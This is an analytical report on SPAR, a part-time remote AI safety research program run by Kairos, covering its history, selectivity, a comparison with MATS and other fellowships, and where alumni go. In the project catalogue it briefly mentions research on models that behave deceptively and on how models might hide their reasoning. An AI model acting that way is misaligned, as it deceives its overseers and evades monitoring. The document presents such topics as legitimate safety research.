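# SPAR in the AI safety talent pipeline: its place among training programs and where its alumni go

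## What is SPAR, and how does a round work?

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote program for newcomers to AI safety and policy. Participants, called mentees, spend three months working on a project that a more experienced researcher, their mentor, proposes and supervises. A round is one complete run of the program, from applications to Demo Day, a closing online event. Kairos, a nonprofit that helps people enter the field, took over SPAR in 2024.

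SPAR is a volunteer program and, according to Kairos, the largest research fellowship on risks from advanced AI. In AI safety, a fellowship is a fixed-term training or research program with mentoring, paid or unpaid. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm; SPAR defines it for applicants as "ensuring powerful AI systems follow human intentions". The field's talent pipeline is the chain of courses, programs and first jobs through which people enter it.

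### From a student club to Kairos

SPAR takes its name from the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, which the student group Stanford AI Alignment ran. In early 2023 the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students took over the name and much of the material for its own program. In a post a few months later, SPAR's Berkeley founders reported that twelve researchers, from organizations including Anthropic and Redwood Research, had proposed projects for the first round. Thirty-four Berkeley students and 62 people from outside Berkeley applied, and the mentors accepted 17 of the Berkeley students and 21 of the others.

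The organizers started preparing about a month before the semester. One of them expected three to five projects, and a single person did most of the work. They had not applied for funding, so they could not promptly reimburse mentees for computing costs. Once projects were under way, the organizers mostly left them alone, which saved time but made it hard for them to notice when a project was going off track.

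The founders had two reasons for thinking the thing worth building anyway. One concerned students. University AI safety groups had by then settled on a standard introductory course, but a technically strong student who finished it had no equally common next step. Research seemed a good candidate, since many of the strongest students preferred it to other activities, and a finished project would tell them something about their potential as researchers. (A commenter on the post cautioned that this signal is noisy: a bad result says little about a beginner, and a good one may come from luck or able teammates.)

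The other reason was that groups at several universities had tried small research programs and had run short of organizers and mentors. The founders thought a central administration serving many campuses would fix the shortage of organizers, and they looked to graduate students for mentors. MATS, a more selective research program, mostly relied on well-established researchers as mentors. The founders believed that graduate students, and some of MATS's own participants, could supervise undergraduates well if they had a good project in mind. SPAR's later growth has depended largely on this being true, because a program that needs a mentor for every few mentees can only grow as fast as it finds mentors.

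From fall 2023, groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized SPAR together, matching students around the world with advisers. They took applications in two waves because some universities run on semesters and others on quarters. In May 2024, Lauren M (2024) reported in *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* that a small team outside the university groups now ran the program and would also seek participants who weren't students. Kairos launched later that year to run SPAR, then in its fifth round, and a second program for organizers of university AI safety groups. In November, agucova (2024) called for spring 2025 mentors in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*.

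### A round, step by step

The spring 2026 round took a little over six months. Mentor applications opened on 5 November 2025, mentees applied between 17 December and 14 January, and the research ran from 16 February to 16 May.

A round begins with mentors, who each propose a project that a small team can finish in three months of part-time work. SPAR wants each proposal to explain clearly how the result would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The projects cover a wide range of subjects, which SPAR expanded for spring 2026 to include biosecurity. It rarely accepts biosecurity projects that need a laboratory, because everyone works remotely.

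The SPAR team then vets the prospective mentors. It usually expects research experience comparable to that of a late-stage PhD student or someone who has been through MATS. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs may propose anything within SPAR's areas, whereas junior graduate students and MATS participants have to stay close to research they already do. Undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional circumstances. In its call for fall 2025, SPAR did not ask for mentoring experience and promised guidance to first-time mentors.

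What mentees find when applications open is a catalogue. For spring 2026 SPAR listed 137 projects, and a few of them give an idea of the scale:

- Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wanted to measure whether language models identify more with the conversation in front of them than with their underlying weights.
- Katja Grace of AI Impacts had data from four surveys of AI experts and wanted someone to look for patterns and publish them.
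- Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio proposed comparing the screening of synthetic DNA orders with three to five older regimes for controlling dangerous goods, such as those for drug precursors.

These projects have a clear endpoint. Several start from data or methods the mentor already has, which is probably why they can be finished in three months of part-time work.

Applicants apply to particular projects, and each mentor judges the applications to their own project. Mentors write their own application questions and decide how many people to take, which can be none. Undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals are all eligible. Mentors of technical projects tend to look for a background in machine learning, mathematics or a similar subject, while mentors of policy projects tend to look for one in law, economics or international relations. SPAR does not require research experience,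 and many mentees have had none.

This arrangement makes luck and choice of project matter a lot. In fall 2025, one project drew 249 applications and another drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 20% for those who applied to three to five and 33% for six to ten. Part of that rise may be because people who apply to more projects have more time or skills that fit more projects, so the figures don't show how much an extra application helps any one person. SPAR has no single standard of admission. A mentor who needs an economist will turn down a brilliant programmer, and SPAR tells rejected applicants that the gap between them and the people accepted can be small.

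Mentees then work 5 to 20 hours a week. Over the 13 weeks of the spring 2026 round, that is between 65 hours (less than two full-time weeks) and 260 hours (six and a half), so two SPAR alumni may have done very different amounts of research. Mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on the whole team. Projects in the fall 2025 round averaged nearly four mentees, so a mentor with a team of that size who gave only the minimum had about half an hour a week for each mentee.

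Written reports keep the SPAR team informed. In *Mentor*, a mid-2025 listing, SPAR required midterm and final reports, reasoning that both sides need something clear to show for their work.

The round ends with Demo Day, held in Gather Town, a website where visitors walk an avatar around a virtual hall. Anyone can register. On 13 December 2025, SPAR scheduled an hour and a half of posters and an hour of short talks, followed by a career fair with the first half hour reserved for SPAR participants. The employers and programs at the fair included METR, which measures what AI models can do, and MATS. A similar group took part the previous May, along with the AI companies Goodfire and Gray Swan (SPAR, 2025). Demo Day also has prizes, which totaled $7,000 over one recent year. The official program ends after Demo Day, but many mentors and mentees continue working together.

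SPAR funds research expenses but does not pay people for their time. A project can apply for up to $30,000 for costs such as computing power and access to commercial AI models. The terms look much the same in the latest call for mentors, *Mentor a SPAR Fall 2026 Research Project*, which had a deadline of 17 July 2026. Mentors volunteer 2 to 10 hours a week, and funding is available for research expenses.

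### Growth and selectivity

SPAR has grown at every step for which there are figures. When applications opened for spring 2025, SPAR announced 46 projects. For fall 2025 it expected to accept over 200 mentees and ended up with 309, in 55 countries. *Kairos' Head of SPAR*, a job posting from mid-2026, cites more than 400 mentees per round, presumably referring to spring 2026. Kairos (2026) published the newest figures around the start of September, shortly before the fall 2026 round.

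| Round | Projects | Applications | Mentees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2023 | 12 | 96 | 38 |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | not given | over 160 |
| Fall 2025 | 80 to 90 | not given | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | 137 | about 2,400 | over 400 |
| Fall 2026 | not given | about 6,000 | "well over 500" expected |

In 2023 the mentors accepted 38 of 96 applicants, or 40%. For fall 2026, taking 500 to 600 mentees from 6,000 applicants would put the rate at 8% to 10%. It could be nearer 13% if the intake exceeds the forecast by as much as it did in fall 2025. These rates assume that Kairos counted each applicant once. If it counted every application to every project, a person's chance of getting in would be well above 10%.

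The two applicant pools differed too much for the four- or fivefold drop in the acceptance rate to show that SPAR has become that much more selective. In 2023 applicants had about a week to apply, and the project descriptions asked for strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning, which must have put off most people without it. Berkeley students also had an advantage because mentors saw their applications first. Half of them got in, compared with a third of other applicants. The 2026 round was open to applicants worldwide and covered policy and biosecurity as well as machine learning. By then, SPAR had for years encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every criterion.

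Kairos reports that many more of the recent applications are weak. The number of strong ones has also risen, but more slowly. Many applicants say recent events in AI, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, prompted them to apply. Between spring and fall 2026, applications rose two and a half times while places rose by perhaps a quarter. A strong applicant's odds depend on how many other strong applicants there are, and Kairos has not given that number. I would guess the odds are now longer, but by much less than the overall acceptance rate suggests.

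### Kairos's money and its plans for SPAR

In the same announcement, Kairos disclosed a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grant is for Kairos as a whole, which besides SPAR supports university groups, holds short in-person workshops and runs a residency for generalists, meaning people who mainly run programs and organizations rather than do research. Kairos also plans to start an incubator for new organizations in early 2027. It had grown from three employees in January 2026 to twelve by the time of the announcement, and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. It also said it had identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs in AI safety after one of its programs.

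With the money, Kairos is changing how it runs SPAR. It had designed the program so that each additional mentee cost very little, and in its 2025 profile it called its lean team "a feature, not a bug". It still wants SPAR to use staff time economically, but it now intends to stop limiting spending on things like computing and to hire more people. A new lead has already started. Research managers, who help participants plan and finish their projects alongside the mentor, are to give particular support to newer and less experienced mentors, and Kairos also promises mentees better follow-up. The job posting *Kairos' SPAR Research Manager* offers $130,000 to $190,000 a year for work that includes troubleshooting, helping to scope projects and running monthly events.

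This addresses the weakness the Berkeley organizers noticed in 2023, when only the mentor was watching each project. It also follows from relying on junior mentors, who are easier to find than senior ones but more likely to need help. Whether research managers improve the research is a separate question that matters more as the rounds grow.

One commenter on the announcement, otherwise friendly, worried that Kairos was taking on too many new directions and underestimating how hard it would be to tell success from failure in each. Another asked what would stop the people Kairos trains from helping AI companies move faster. Somebody who runs a university group replied that Kairos screens for applicants who care about the risks. They added that safety is so much more neglected than capabilities (the work of making AI more powerful) that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher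 would still be worthwhile. The questioner disagreed, arguing that safety researchers might be in short supply if the current pace of AI progress takes nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher and high salaries already draw plenty of people into capabilities. In that case, training more safety researchers could speed the companies up.

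## How does SPAR compare with other AI safety training programs?

SPAR takes more time than an introductory course and much less than a full-time fellowship. Five better-known programs cover that range. BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses, and AI Safety Camp runs part-time research projects much like SPAR's. The other three pay people to do research full-time for a few months: ERA in Cambridge, LASR Labs in London, and MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London.

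### The programs

BlueDot started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and has now trained 12,000 people. Most begin with a 25-hour introduction to where AI is heading and how it could go wrong. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes the course as being for people "new to working on AI safety, not new to thinking hard". Participants read and write for three hours, then join a two-hour video discussion with around eight others, led by an expert. They do this five times, over five days or five weeks. BlueDot tells applicants it doesn't care about their CVs, and recent groups have included teachers and lawyers. A follow-up course on technical safety takes 30 hours, and one on governance takes 40.

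These courses end with a certificate. For people who want to make something, BlueDot also has a 30-hour Project Sprint, in which they carry out a small piece of safety research or engineering with weekly mentoring from an expert. Graduates of the technical course get priority, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, and people who aren't comfortable coding can write something like a blog post instead. BlueDot's job listing, *Mentor*, offers about $50 an hour for four sessions of roughly five hours each. That is about 20 paid hours for a whole group, whereas a SPAR mentor volunteers between 26 and 130 hours over a 13-week round.

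AI Safety Camp is the program most like SPAR. It started in 2018. Participants work online, part-time and unpaid, in teams whose leaders proposed the projects. ERA and LASR Labs are a much bigger commitment, since fellows have to be in Cambridge for ERA or London for LASR Labs and can't easily keep another job. ERA has a governance track as well as a technical one. LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people at a time. They work in small teams and aim to finish a paper.

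MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, and in 2026 it went from two cohorts a year to three. Each fellow works on a research project with one or more mentors, usually writes a research plan halfway through, and presents the results at a closing symposium. According to its *Autumn 2026* terms, MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week but will accept 20 from an exceptionally strong candidate with other serious responsibilities. It also allows some fellows to work remotely if their mentor agrees.

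MATS pays its fellows well, and the pay is rising. Fellows in the summer 2026 cohort received $15,000 for 12 weeks. The cohort that starts in January 2027 will be offered $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, along with housing, meals and travel. Computing budgets go up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical projects. SPAR limits computing to $30,000 per project, which is at most $7,500 each for a team of four. MATS fellows can also apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and more than 80% of those who apply get it.

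MATS is more selective than SPAR, though its eligibility rules are almost as open. Anyone over 18 can apply, and prior experience in AI safety isn't necessary. Of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. For SPAR's spring 2026 round, the figure was roughly 17%, if Kairos counted each applicant once. The surge in SPAR applications that fall has probably narrowed the gap.

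SPAR and MATS also choose applicants differently. SPAR leaves the decision to each mentor from the start. For summer 2026, MATS first used language models to screen applications and score them against set criteria, and only 804 applicants reached the mentors. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS gave every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test, then tested the coding and research judgment of technical applicants who advanced.

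Even with all this testing, MATS surely rejects some applicants who would have done as well as some of the 6% it accepts. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The test may still be useful for ruling out weak applicants, since one would expect a fairly weak relation among people who had all passed the same selection.

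### Hours, pay and place

| Program | Figures from | Time per person | Place | Pay | Intake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot Impact courses | Late 2026 | 25 to 40 hours | Online | None | 12,000 people so far |
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks | Online | None | Over 400, from about 2,400 applications |
| AI Safety Camp | 2026 | Part-time | Online | None | — |
| ERA | 2026 | Full-time | Cambridge | Yes | — |
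| LASR Labs | 2026 | Full-time | London | Yes | 12 to 16 |
| MATS | Summer 2026 | 480 hours over 12 weeks | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote | $15,000 plus housing and meals | 126 offers, from 2,203 applications |

A MATS fellow spends nearly twice as many hours on research as the most committed SPAR mentee and more than seven times as many as the least committed. Anyone working 40 hours a week, as at ERA or LASR Labs, passes SPAR's maximum of 260 hours in the seventh week. The MATS extension adds between 1,000 and 2,100 hours for fellows who continue full-time, so comparing their work with a SPAR mentee's makes little sense.

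The two programs' hours overlap in some cases. A fellow whom MATS allows to work 20 hours a week would do 240 hours in 12 weeks, slightly less than SPAR's maximum. That maximum is for a single project, but in 2025 SPAR let mentees join more than one and only checked on people whose commitments totaled more than 30 hours a week. Someone working 30 hours a week would do 390 hours in a round.

Mentoring differs less than these totals suggest. MATS fellows can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, or one hour for every 40 they work. SPAR mentors spend at least about half an hour a week per mentee, so somebody working 20 hours a week also gets one hour in 40, and somebody working five hours gets one in ten. This comparison overstates SPAR's mentoring a little, because its figure covers everything the mentor does for the project, while MATS's covers only meetings. The big difference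 is in the support beyond mentoring. MATS gives each fellow a desk among dozens of people doing similar work and a research manager, and most of these managers meet their fellows weekly.

Contact with peers seems to matter a lot. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. SPAR mentees have teammates and can join virtual coffee chats and occasional meetups, but they probably get much less contact with peers than MATS participants do.

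### Alumni outcomes, as the programs count them

BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course", but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it followed up. The figure seems inconsistent with its other claims. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, but in *Technical AI Safety* BlueDot puts the number of alumni "now working on making AI go well" in the hundreds. On the same page as the 25% claim, it also says that only a few thousand people in the world do such work. Perhaps the percentage covers only recent graduates, or counts a wider range of jobs. Either way, multiplying it by the number of people BlueDot has trained won't show how many of them do this work.

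LASR Labs says in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has not published a report explaining how it calculated this figure. Each cohort has 12 to 16 people, so one person's career changes the cohort's figure by six to eight percentage points. AI Safety Camp has gone further than the other programs by paying for an outside assessment and publishing it in full.

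MATS publishes the most about where its alumni go. In its call for summer 2026, it reported that about 80% of them were working directly in AI safety or security. It now gives 75%, counting only people who finished before 2026. The drop could as easily come from a different way of counting as from a real change.

Older data from the 2024 survey give some idea of what might be behind such a number. The survey went to people from MATS's first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on keeping AI systems under control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these groups make up 78%, close to the current claim, but more than a third of that 78% had no employer in the field. The true share could also be anywhere from 36%, if nobody who failed to reply worked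 on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is probably not reliable enough to show what share of alumni work in safety jobs. Its 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS gives no response rate. If MATS contacted all 446 fellows it counted in its call for summer 2026, about 28% replied. According to the written summary, between 50% and more than 80% of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organizations. But the figures in the accompanying table imply 95%, across the 106 people whom MATS could match to a cohort. The same table shows 81% working at frontier AI companies, so either many people are counted twice or the table contains a mistake. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and should be read as an upper bound.

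When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. SPAR can offer all of these in some form, but a reference from a mentor who saw 65 hours of work will carry less weight than one based on 480 hours.

### Is there a ladder?

People in the field commonly picture these programs as a ladder. A newcomer takes a course, does a first project with a mentor through a program such as SPAR, wins a place in a full-time fellowship and then gets a job. Course providers encourage this view. BlueDot calls its courses the main entry point to the field and promises to help graduates of its technical course get into fellowships, including SPAR, ERA, LASR Labs and MATS.

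Some people do move up through the programs this way. Naci Cankaya, who studies how countries could verify each other's AI development, did research with a mentor at SPAR and another at MATS before joining the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to MATS. But nobody has to start at the bottom, since MATS and SPAR both accept people with no background in AI safety. People also move down, like one respondent to the 2024 survey who had finished MATS and was working on a project at AI Safety Camp. Because SPAR recruits some of its mentors from MATS, a person can be a trainee in one program and a supervisor in another within a year or so.

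A "readiness grid" from 2026 tries to improve on the ladder by adding a second dimension. Its columns separate technical research, policy and generalist work, and its rows are four stages of readiness:

- Stage 0 has things anyone can start this week, such as reading groups and hackathons.
- Stage 1 has structured introductions, including BlueDot's courses.
- Stage 2 is for a first research project with a mentor. SPAR, AI Safety Camp, ERA and LASR Labs are all here.
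- Stage 3 has competitive and mostly full-time programs, including MATS.

The grid was meant to help programs point rejected applicants toward something that suited them better. Its creator filled it in with help from the AI model Claude and admitted that the placements were "somewhat vibes based". One reader liked the grid but called it "wild" to put SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same box as ERA. They proposed sorting programs into part-time unpaid ones, competitive full-time paid ones and an elite tier above those.

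The table is a useful guide to time, pay and location. Participants in SPAR and AI Safety Camp work a few hours a week from home, while ERA and LASR Labs pay people to give up their other work and come to a particular city. Size also matters. A program with 12 to 16 places can't be a realistic fallback for most of the people SPAR turns away, and a program that takes over 400 is bound to have a wider range of ability. Treating the four programs as interchangeable would be a serious mistake for anyone using the table to redirect applicants.

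The grid does reflect a similarity in the work itself. In all four programs, people carry out a real project under supervision, often for the first time. The reader's division, which separates programs by pay, hides that similarity. It also hides how much SPAR projects differ. If the mentor whose project drew 249 applications took four people, the acceptance rate was 1.6%, well below MATS's overall rate (though MATS's most popular mentors may be as selective). The grid has the same problem with MATS, since it puts the policy track in stage 2 and the other tracks in stage 3. A single category can't describe programs this varied. For anyone deciding where to apply, the reader's division is still the better starting point, because time and money determine which programs a person can do at all.

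### Who can take part

SPAR's clearest advantage is that people can take part without moving or giving up work or study. A nurse interested in biosecurity, a student in the middle of a degree, or someone in a country with no AI safety organization can work on a project for five hours a week. MATS would usually ask them to take three months off and move to California or England. It sponsors J-1 visas for the United States, but fellows on those visas can't work part-time, and it doesn't sponsor visas for London. The Project Sprint and AI Safety Camp are the nearest alternatives for people who can't move, but the sprint is less than half as long as SPAR's minimum.

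Working part-time is also a low-risk way to find out whether research suits you. A mentee who discovers after three months that it doesn't has lost some evenings and weekends, whereas someone who left a job for a fellowship has more to lose, although the stipend makes up for some of it.

Full-time programs are easier for some people to manage. A person who lives from paycheck to paycheck may not be able to spend 20 unpaid hours a week on research on top of a job, but could live on MATS's stipend with free housing. BlueDot addresses this problem with career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who want to leave their jobs to work in AI safety.

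SPAR may start paying mentees or mentors too. When Kairos advertised for a new head of SPAR in 2026, it was considering adding stipends and a third round each year. MATS's newest stipend works out to $40 per hour of research. Paying 500 mentees at that rate for an average of ten hours a week would cost about $2.6 million a round. Four rounds would use about a fifth of Kairos's $50 million grant.

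## Where do SPAR's alumni go?

About 80 people have taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after going through a Kairos program. Kairos gave this figure in its 2026 funding announcement, based on what it called a "shallow retrospective". The count covers all of its programs, including those for university group organizers and short student workshops. Kairos hasn't said how many of the 80 were SPAR mentees, so we can't calculate SPAR's placement rate from this figure.

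To find these people, Kairos had an AI agent go through the records of its past programs and search for anyone now working full-time in AI safety. Staff then confirmed the job of each person the agent found and decided whether the employer was a "mission-aligned organization in AI safety or policy", which Kairos describes as a relatively high bar.

Kairos calls the result conservative, and it probably is. The manual check removed false matches, but nobody checked the people the agent didn't flag. The count also leaves out part-time jobs and graduate study. But Kairos hasn't published a list of the employers, so outsiders can't judge how strict the criteria were.

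Kairos also believes it is mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the 80 hadn't taken part in any other organization's programs. To test that, it would need a comparison group, and none of the 17 programs audited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* has published one.

### How many alumni there are

Around the time of the fall 2025 round, Kairos said SPAR had supported more than 800 people and led to more than 50 publications. Adding the roughly 400 mentees of spring 2026 gives about 1,200 alumni. The true number is lower if the 800 includes mentors or if Kairos counted returning participants more than once.

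Even if all 80 people had been SPAR mentees, they would make up only about 7% of those 1,200. But a third of the 1,200 finished in May 2026, a few months before Kairos published its count, and many of them can't have had time to find a job. Excluding that third raises the maximum to 10%. Both percentages include only the people Kairos found, so the share of alumni who work in the field could be higher. Many mentees are undergraduates, who may not look for a full-time job for years.

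### Other fellowships

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, has the best data on moves between programs. Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had done at least one of nine late-stage fellowships, which could lead directly into a job. The nine include MATS, ERA, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Apart Labs, but not SPAR. SPAR appears in the data only when someone from one of the nine also listed it, so the data leave out people who went straight from SPAR into a job or left the field.

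Of the 647 people, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship beforehand, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterward. Clay was surprised that so few had done one before and took it as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of programs. If so, only a minority of fellows go from a course to SPAR to a full-time fellowship. But Clay also points out that people are much less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn, and they would usually have done those first.

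Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between SPAR and MATS, the same number as between GovAI and ERA and the most for any pair of programs.

| Pair of programs | People who moved between them |
| --- | --- |
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| Apart Labs and SPAR | 5 |

The 13 are about 6% of the 218 MATS fellows in the data and 29% of the 45 who listed any other fellowship, so SPAR is fairly common among MATS fellows who do more than one program. For Apart Labs, the five people are nearly 10% of 52 profiles.

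The 6% is the share of MATS fellows who also did SPAR, not the share of SPAR alumni who reached MATS, and SPAR has had many more participants than MATS. Clay's links also cover moves in either direction. Across all programs, 33 of the 218 MATS fellows had done another fellowship before MATS and 15 did one after, so all 13 could in principle have gone from MATS to SPAR. Most probably went from SPAR to MATS, since MATS is the more advanced program.

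MATS had counted 446 fellows by its call for summer 2026. If 6% of them had also done SPAR, that would be about 27 people, or roughly 3% of the 800 whom Kairos says SPAR had supported. The true share could be several times higher because so many people leave SPAR off their profiles.

MATS treats SPAR as good preparation. In its advice to applicants, MATS lists SPAR first among the research programs they could join to gain experience. It also tells them to show their skills through publications or blog posts and to build strong references.

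The results of a SPAR project probably help an applicant more than listing SPAR on an application form. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examined the summer 2026 applications, including how many kinds of involvement in AI safety each person listed. If one applicant whom a mentor wanted and one whom no mentor wanted were randomly chosen, the first would have the higher count 52.5% of the time (with ties split evenly), barely better than chance. Someone with one substantial project can have the same count as someone with three superficial ones.

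MATS could have compared SPAR alumni with other applicants directly, but a bug in its form gave people who said they had done a research program the questions about courses, and vice versa. Only those who ticked both gave reliable details of which programs they had done.

Other parts of the same analysis are more encouraging for SPAR mentees. Across several cohorts, MATS found an applicant's publication record to be its most consistent signal. References from people at AI safety organizations were also more closely linked to selection than any other type of reference. A mentee can get both a publication and such a reference from one good project, but MATS asks for two references, so most will need to find a second referee elsewhere.

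Applicants don't always take the programs in order. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one person's applications to both SPAR and MATS. The MATS application took 22 hours, including a work test for one mentor, and ended without an offer. SPAR at first rejected the applicant from every project. Two mentors who had done interviews were surprised and got in touch, and a conversation with Kairos revealed a misunderstanding about how selection worked. The applicant then got a place. For someone in this position, SPAR comes after a MATS rejection and perhaps before another attempt.

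### Jobs at labs, institutes and nonprofits

SPAR reports that past mentees have found part-time and full-time jobs in AI safety, but it gives no numbers. Kairos has not said how many of its 80 people went to AI companies, government institutes or nonprofits. The remaining evidence is a few individual cases, most of them from programs advertising their successes.

Naci Cankaya's path through SPAR and MATS to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best documented. Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, studied AI hardware and its supply chains with Aaron Scher at SPAR and Mauricio Baker at MATS, according to MATS. Scher also works at MIRI, and offered several projects in SPAR's spring 2026 round on how countries could monitor each other's AI chips. That connection could have helped Cankaya get the job, though MATS doesn't say whether it did. Cankaya also had a full-time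 fellowship between SPAR and MIRI, so SPAR deserves only part of the credit.

Another mentee, whom SPAR identifies only as Greta, was offered an AI safety role at Google during the program and started work as it ended. Greta felt the experience had helped. The offer came before the project was finished, so a completed paper or a Demo Day presentation can't have been the reason for it. SPAR may have helped Greta in the interviews or strengthened an application that was already good.

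MATS's staff biographies are a small check on these success stories. At least six of its staff took a BlueDot course before joining, and two took part in AI Safety Camp. The only one who mentions SPAR is Chris, a research manager who was a mentor there after 12 years at Google. This is weak evidence about SPAR, because most of its alumni are recent and MATS tends to hire people with long careers. Checking the staff of research organizations that hire junior people would be more informative.

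### Graduate study

Neither SPAR nor Kairos publishes how many mentees go on to a master's degree or a PhD. Graduate school is a natural next step for people who join as undergraduates, and some mentors are well placed to help. Dawn Song at Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, who both led projects in spring 2026, are professors in fields where a research reference matters a lot for admission.

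Leaving this route out understates SPAR's results. Someone who spends five years on a PhD in AI safety is doing the kind of work SPAR hopes for but would not normally appear among the 80. The route may be losing some appeal, though. Kairos has noticed more people taking big risks to enter the field quickly, including some who drop out of university.

### Papers, references and contacts

SPAR claims on its website that most projects lead to published papers or preprints with mentees as co-authors. NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, have accepted some of them, and *TIME* has covered others.

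The word "most" looks doubtful given a total of "50+" publications. The spring 2023 and spring 2025 rounds had 58 projects combined. The rounds in between had perhaps another 30 to 80, judging by how many of the 800 people weren't in the known rounds. That would mean between 36% and 57% of finished projects led to a publication. The claim could still be true, because papers often take months to appear and Kairos may have been slow to update its total. Either way, a mentee can't count on a project ending in a paper.

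Employers can also learn little from a five-author paper about what any one author did. To find out whether a mentee designed the experiment or only cleaned the data, they have to ask the mentor. That makes references important, and they are likely to be better when mentor and mentee keep working together after the round. SPAR says many do but gives no number for this either. Some research continues for more than one round. For example, Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri proposed a spring 2026 project on whether AI agents understand their own situation, building on work they had begun with earlier mentees.

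Mentors can also make introductions. One mentee, Noah, praised a mentor for being "extremely willing to share his connections". This must depend heavily on the mentor, since a junior graduate student will know fewer people who are hiring than a researcher at a large nonprofit.

Demo Day is supposed to make up for some of that difference by having every mentee present to employers. In December 2025, SPAR planned to present more than 90 projects, but a recruiter who spent ten minutes at each poster could have seen only nine during the session. The career fair that followed gave mentees another chance to meet employers. Nobody has published how many jobs or fellowships came from either event.

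Kairos seems to recognize the problem. It now says that its programs are only as useful as its ability to tell others who the most promising participants are, and that organizations in the field are bad at sharing this information. It is building Talent Commons, a database that other programs and employers will be able to search for candidates. People will be able to see everything on their own profiles and opt out at any time. A few organizations in the United States are testing it. A good entry there could help a mentee with a little-known mentor more than an afternoon at Demo Day would.

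### Mentees who become mentors

Some SPAR mentees could eventually return as mentors, but the requirements make it difficult to do so quickly. A mentee who started with no research experience won't reach the level SPAR expects of mentors in 260 hours of part-time work. Going through MATS first is the fastest obvious way to qualify.

The mentor's side of that route is easy to document. Nina Panickssery was in the summer 2023 MATS cohort, joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several SPAR teams. Robert Krzyzanowski, another MATS alumnus, offered a spring 2026 project on how models might hide their reasoning. At least three other projects in that round had a mentor who listed MATS as an affiliation. SPAR lists mentors' employers but not whether they were once mentees, so the list doesn't show how often the program trains its own mentors.

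### How quickly alumni reach the field

When Kairos started in 2024, it estimated that the most talented people in its programs would take one to three years to begin having an impact, and it worried that they might be too late if AI advanced quickly. It now estimates five to nine months and is expanding its support for people early in their careers as a result.

The new estimate applies only to a minority of participants. For SPAR, Kairos has in mind roughly the top tenth, or about 40 people in a round of 400, and it gives no estimate for the rest. It also doesn't define impact precisely or say whether it counts time from when people join a program or from when they finish.

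Kairos thinks the main reason for the change is a stronger sense of urgency. Besides the students who leave university, it describes people quitting well-paid jobs in other industries to train full-time for AI safety work. That explanation is plausible, but the original figure of one to three years was a new organization's forecast, so some of the difference may come from an error in that forecast rather than a real change.

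The timing of the estimate could also make people look faster than they are. Kairos published it less than seven months after the spring 2026 round began, so any mentee from that round who had already made an impact must have done so in under seven months, while those who will take two years could not yet be counted. Unless Kairos allowed for this, its recent rounds would lower the estimate even if nobody was moving faster. The way it picks the top tenth could have a similar effect if getting a job quickly helps make a person look promising.

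## Does part-time remote mentorship build research talent?

A program like SPAR could find people who are good at research, make them better at it, or move them into careers they wouldn't otherwise have had. It could do the first very well and the other two hardly at all, so each effect needs its own evidence.

To show that SPAR finds able people, Kairos would have to check whether the mentees that mentors rated highly went on to do good work. It would be harder to show that SPAR trains them. Most people learn something in three months anyway, so Kairos would have to test mentees' skills before and after the round and compare their improvement with that of similar people who didn't take part. Measuring SPAR's effect on careers would require knowing what mentees would have done without it.

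Good results from SPAR's first Berkeley round aren't enough to show that mentorship builds research talent. The organizers reported that successful applicants tended to have good research experience in machine learning already. If one of them then co-wrote a strong paper, the mentor may have taught them how, or SPAR may have admitted someone who could already do it, which is called a selection effect. The organizers also required participants who were new to AI safety to take a student-led course during the same semester, so even a real improvement might have come from the course.

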